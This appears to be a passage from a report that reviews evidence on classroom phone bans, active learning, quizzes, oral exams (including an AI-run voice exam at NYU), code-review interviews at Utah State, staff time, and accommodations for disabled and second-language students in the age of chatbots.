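In a much larger trial, researchers randomly assigned nearly 17,000 students in India either to put their phones in a box at the start of each lecture or to carry on as usual. Students whose phones were collected got grades 0.086 SD higher, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *A new RCT on banning smartphones in the classroom* (2025), and first-year and weaker students gained more. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can Classroom Cell Phone Bans Boost Grades?* reports a gain of 0.07 SD and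 says the trial ran for a semester at ten institutions. Both figures amount to an average gain of less than one mark on an exam with an SD of 10 marks.

Students who had lived with the phone ban became more supportive of such rules, so Toronto's law students may also come to like theirs.

Other trials support using devices for a purpose. LSE's *We shouldn’t ban smartphones in the classroom for older teens* describes randomised trials with over 1,000 teenagers and young adults at a vocational school in China. Learning improved when teachers built phones into the lesson and told students how to use them. Chicago's device ban allows for this by making an exception for particular activities.

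The West Point trial took place years before students could have a chatbot answer the professor's question. A device ban may be more beneficial now, because chatbots give students another reason to stop listening. But a chatbot might also help a lost student catch up during the lecture. The trial doesn't show which effect is larger, and it didn't cover chatbot use after class.

### Solving problems in class

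Teachers can use time in a device-free room for exercises that students used to do at home. The main evidence that this helps is a 2014 meta-analysis by Scott Freeman and colleagues of 225 studies that compared ordinary lectures with active learning in university science, engineering and mathematics. In active learning, students spend at least part of the class working on problems, discussing questions or answering them with clickers. Students in the active classes scored 0.47 standard deviations higher on exams and similar tests, and 22% of them failed, compared with 34% in the lecture courses.

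This is a large gain by the standards of education research, but teachers who change their methods are probably keener than most, and the results may not carry over to history or law. The studies also compare in-class practice with lectures, not homework. They support replacing listening with practice, but when a teacher moves the weekly problem sheet into class, students also lose some of the time they used to spend on problems alone, and the studies don't show how much that matters.

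Some teachers make room for exercises in class by using a flipped classroom, in which students watch recorded lectures beforehand. Meta-analyses generally find small positive effects on learning. A student can now have a chatbot summarise the recording and arrive knowing only the summary, but the teacher is there to see when the student gets stuck on the exercises.

### Frequent quizzes

Quizzes come closest to both protecting grades from chatbot use and helping students learn. A 2021 meta-analysis by Chunliang Yang and colleagues, covering 222 classroom studies and more than 48,000 students, found that quizzing raised achievement by 0.50 SD on average. Similarly, in laboratory research on retrieval practice, people who recalled a passage remembered more of it a week later than those who reread it.

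A quiz gives students a reason to study, and answering it is practice in itself. The Chinese secondary pupils had exams every month and most of those who used chatbots still rushed their homework, so the incentive alone may be weak. But even a student who has done none of the reading spends a weekly ten-minute quiz trying to remember the course. The quiz also shows the teacher early on which students can't do unaided what their homework suggests they can.

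These benefits depend on supervision, because students who take the quiz at home can get the answers from a chatbot instead of recalling them. Quizzes also work best for material with definite answers and give little practice in building a long argument.

### Oral exams

An oral exam lets a teacher accept take-home work without establishing who wrote it. *AI Can Do Your Homework. Now What?* (2026), a report on a workshop for computing teachers, notes that live questioning remains effective however a student produced the work, because the student is present and answering. The most consistent objection at the workshop was that this is hard to do with many students.

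*You won't be able to AI your way through an oral exam* (Gecker, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes several oral exam formats at American universities. At Cornell University, Chris Schaffer requires his 70 biomedical engineering students to defend their written problem sets in 20-minute sessions several times a semester. He and his teaching assistants grade only the defence. A religious studies professor at Cornell has replaced the final exam with a 30-minute conversation, and another engineering course there gives each of its 180 students a four-minute mock interview. At the University of Pennsylvania, Emily Hammer pairs written papers with oral exams in her seminars. She forbids AI but tells students she can't enforce the rule, and warns them that defending a paper they didn't write will be very stressful.

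Less is known about how fairly examiners mark oral exams. Written exams can be marked anonymously, but an oral examiner sees and hears the student and may be influenced by an accent, a confident manner or an earlier impression. According to *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026), two limits recur in research on oral exams in computing: examiner hours grow with enrolment, and consistency depends on scripting the questions. A department could measure consistency by recording a sample of exams and having a second examiner mark them without seeing the first mark.

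Many students find oral exams frightening. The same paper cites a set of courses with hundreds of students in which stress fell after the first exam and students from different demographic groups reported positive experiences. The fall in stress suggests holding a short practice round before one that counts. Carolyn Aslan, who leads Cornell's training in oral exams, recommends explaining the format in advance and starting with easy questions. She adds that a quiet student sometimes speaks up for the first time in a one-to-one meeting. These steps should help with ordinary nerves, but a student with a serious anxiety disorder or a stammer may still need another format.

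### Exams run by AI

*Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (Ipeirotis and Rizakos, 2026) describes a way to avoid the cost of examiners. At New York University's business school, a chatbot with a synthetic voice asked students about their group projects and followed up on their answers. Three language models graded each transcript separately, then again after reading one another's assessments. The system examined 36 students in autumn 2025 and 37 in spring 2026. Grading cost less than a dollar per exam, and one subscription covered all the speaking time.

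One student told Gecker that the conversation felt choppy and that the chatbot was confusing because it asked several questions at once. Better software should fix these problems. Security is a bigger problem, because students took the autumn exam at home, whenever they chose. A student could have used a second chatbot to listen to the questions and write the answers. A supervised room would prevent this, and one invigilator could watch many students at once.

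The three graders may also make the same mistakes, since language models learn from similar text. Their agreement therefore doesn't prove that a grade is right, and a teacher would still need to check a sample. The project, with 73 students over two terms, shows that such an exam can run cheaply, but it didn't test whether students learn more.

### A programming course that allowed AI and added interviews

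The most detailed evidence on regular oral assessment comes from Utah State University. In *Allowing Generative AI in CS1 with Code Review Interviews*, Fowles, Falor and colleagues (2026) studied an introductory programming course that banned AI from its assignments in 2023 and 2024 but allowed it in autumn 2025. After each weekly assignment, each of the 96 students had to explain their code to a trained teaching assistant in a 15-minute interview. The interview made up 70% of the assignment mark and the code 30%. To free up time, the teacher dropped one of the three weekly classes and moved the lectures to video.

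The teacher and the two supervised exams were the same in all three years. The table compares the 2025 class's average with those of the earlier classes.

| | Compared with 2023 | Compared with 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| First exam | 2.1% higher | 2.4% higher |
| Second exam | 0.2% lower | 1.8% higher |

None of these differences is statistically significant, but the reported statistics imply that the study could rule out a fall of more than about 3% in any of the four comparisons. However, the exams used multiple-choice and drag-and-drop questions, so they tested reading and tracing code more than writing programs.

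The share of code that students pasted rose from 61% in 2024 to 68% in 2025, according to software that recorded their typing. They still spent about as long on the assignments and pressed about as many keys. Fowles and colleagues suggest that students kept working on their code because they knew they would have to explain it. This fits the survey, in which 90% said the interviews motivated them to understand their code better. Only 27 of 92 students said they had AI write code for them.

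The paper concludes that the interviews can combat the harm from relying on AI too much. The exam results are consistent with that but don't show it, because no group of students was allowed to use AI without interviews. The 61% figure suggests that some of the 2024 students used chatbots despite the ban, although pasted code can come from elsewhere. Allowing AI with weekly interviews seems to have worked about as well as a ban that couldn't be enforced. The flipped classroom may have helped too.

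Students liked the interviews on the whole, and 72% wanted the course to keep them. But 31 of the 92 who listed dislikes complained that some assistants asked harder questions or marked more harshly than others, even though the assistants had practised on mock interviews and had a protocol each week with timed questions and a description of each mark. A department that uses untrained assistants for oral exams should expect more inconsistency. Thirteen students said that interviews ran over time, and one reported missing a class because a session lasted an hour and 20 minutes.

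### Fifty hours a week

Most large courses can use interviews only if they have enough time for them. One round takes the length of one interview multiplied by the number of students.

| Course | Students | Minutes each | Staff hours per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cornell mock interviews | 180 | 4 | 12 |
| Cornell problem-set defence | 70 | 20 | 23 |
| Utah State code review | 96 | 15 | 24 |
| Example of a large course | 200 | 15 | 50 |

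In the large course, 12 weekly assignments would take 600 hours, not counting overruns, missed appointments and time to write up marks. Utah State's courses have grown to more than 200 students with the same 11 assistants, so each now works about four and a half hours a week on this, up from a little over two. Fowles and colleagues do not yet know how the assistants feel about the increase.

Schaffer's assistants recover some of the interview time because they no longer mark the written work. If marking one submission took ten minutes, a course of 200 would save 33 of the 50 hours. A course could also interview a quarter of its students each week, chosen by lottery. That would take 12.5 hours, and a student who never understood the homework would have about a 3% chance of escaping all 12 rounds (0.75¹² ≈ 0.03). The uncertainty might keep most students prepared. But some would face five interviews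 and others one, which makes it hard to give the interviews much weight in the grade. The Utah study didn't test a lottery, since every student was interviewed.

Shorter interviews save time too, but four minutes may be only enough to catch a student who can't explain the work at all.

### Disabled students and slow writers

Timed work penalises anyone who knows the material but writes slowly. Liverpool John Moores University's *Most students with literacy difficulties benefit from reasonable adjustments* describes a test of this in mock exams at secondary schools in England. Pupils with literacy difficulties scored 13.9% higher when they typed instead of writing by hand, and 8.2% higher when they had a quarter more time to write. Yet almost a third of them did not improve with one of these arrangements, and some pupils turn down such help because of the stigma.

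Pupils without literacy difficulties gained even more from typing, at 16.9%. So handwriting held back nearly everyone, and letting only some pupils type gives them an advantage over the rest. At university level, *Handwriting and typing in students with and without additional needs* (2025) compared 16 students who had exam accommodations with 56 who did not. Both groups typed faster than they wrote by hand, but the students with accommodations were slower at both, so a computer doesn't remove the need for extra time.

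The best reply to this objection is to change the exam for the whole class. If a teacher sets questions that most students can finish in an hour, allows two hours and lets everyone type, fewer students need an individual exception and fewer have to reveal a disability to get one. This takes more exam-hall time, and it won't help a student who can't work in a hall. The research on note-taking doesn't help schools decide whom to exempt from a laptop ban either, because none of the studies that Flanigan and colleagues combined took account of disabled students.

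### Students who write in a second language

Students in an exam hall usually have to hand in a first draft, without the time they would have at home to correct its grammar. Markers penalise the errors even when they aren't supposed to judge grammar. Graham and colleagues found that grammatical errors lowered the marks for otherwise identical texts by 0.56 SD, and in three of the five studies markers were told to grade the content. Teachers can reduce the problem by marking the argument first, against written criteria, and by giving language a small, separate share of the marks.

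Handwriting may suit some of these students. In one study that Lestari reviews, students with weaker English did better on handwritten essays, while those with stronger English did equally well in both formats. Oral exams may be harder for these students, because they have to understand a question and answer it within seconds. An examiner can help by showing the question in writing and allowing a minute to think, and neither change makes it much easier to get the answer from a chatbot.

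### New devices in the exam room

Students can cheat in the classroom too, so supervision also has to keep up with what they can bring in, such as glasses with a camera and AI. Times Higher Education's *In-person classes aren't safe from the AI cheating boom* (2026) describes a professor's surprise at how easily students can cheat on class participation work and some exams.

Universities can ban such glasses from exams and inspect frames at the door, as many already do with phones and watches. Students whose prescription lenses are in a banned pair need notice to bring another. A face-to-face interview gives more protection, since a student would have to wait for an answer and read it while the examiner watches. This advantage will shrink as the devices get faster and less visible. Nobody has a reliable figure for how many students use them, so it would be premature to give up on supervised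 exams because of them.

### The long research essay

If universities grade only work done in timed sessions, many students will never write anything longer than they can finish in an afternoon. Handwriting, quizzes and device-free classes do not replace the long essay.

Hammer's pairing of papers with oral exams is the most promising answer, though a student can still prepare for the oral by studying an essay that a chatbot wrote. Such a student may learn a lot about the topic but gets no practice in deciding what to argue. The examiner can make this harder by asking about the choices behind the essay, such as which source the student rejected or what the argument was before the second draft. Notes and early drafts would help the examiner check the answers, although a chatbot can invent those too.

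Holding a 30-minute conversation with each student takes seven and a half hours for a seminar of 15 and 100 hours for a course of 200. For the larger course, most departments will either shorten the conversation or drop the essay. They could also keep the essay as practice, comment on it and give it little weight in the final mark. Students who want to learn to write would still benefit, but those who only want the mark would have even less reason to write it themselves.
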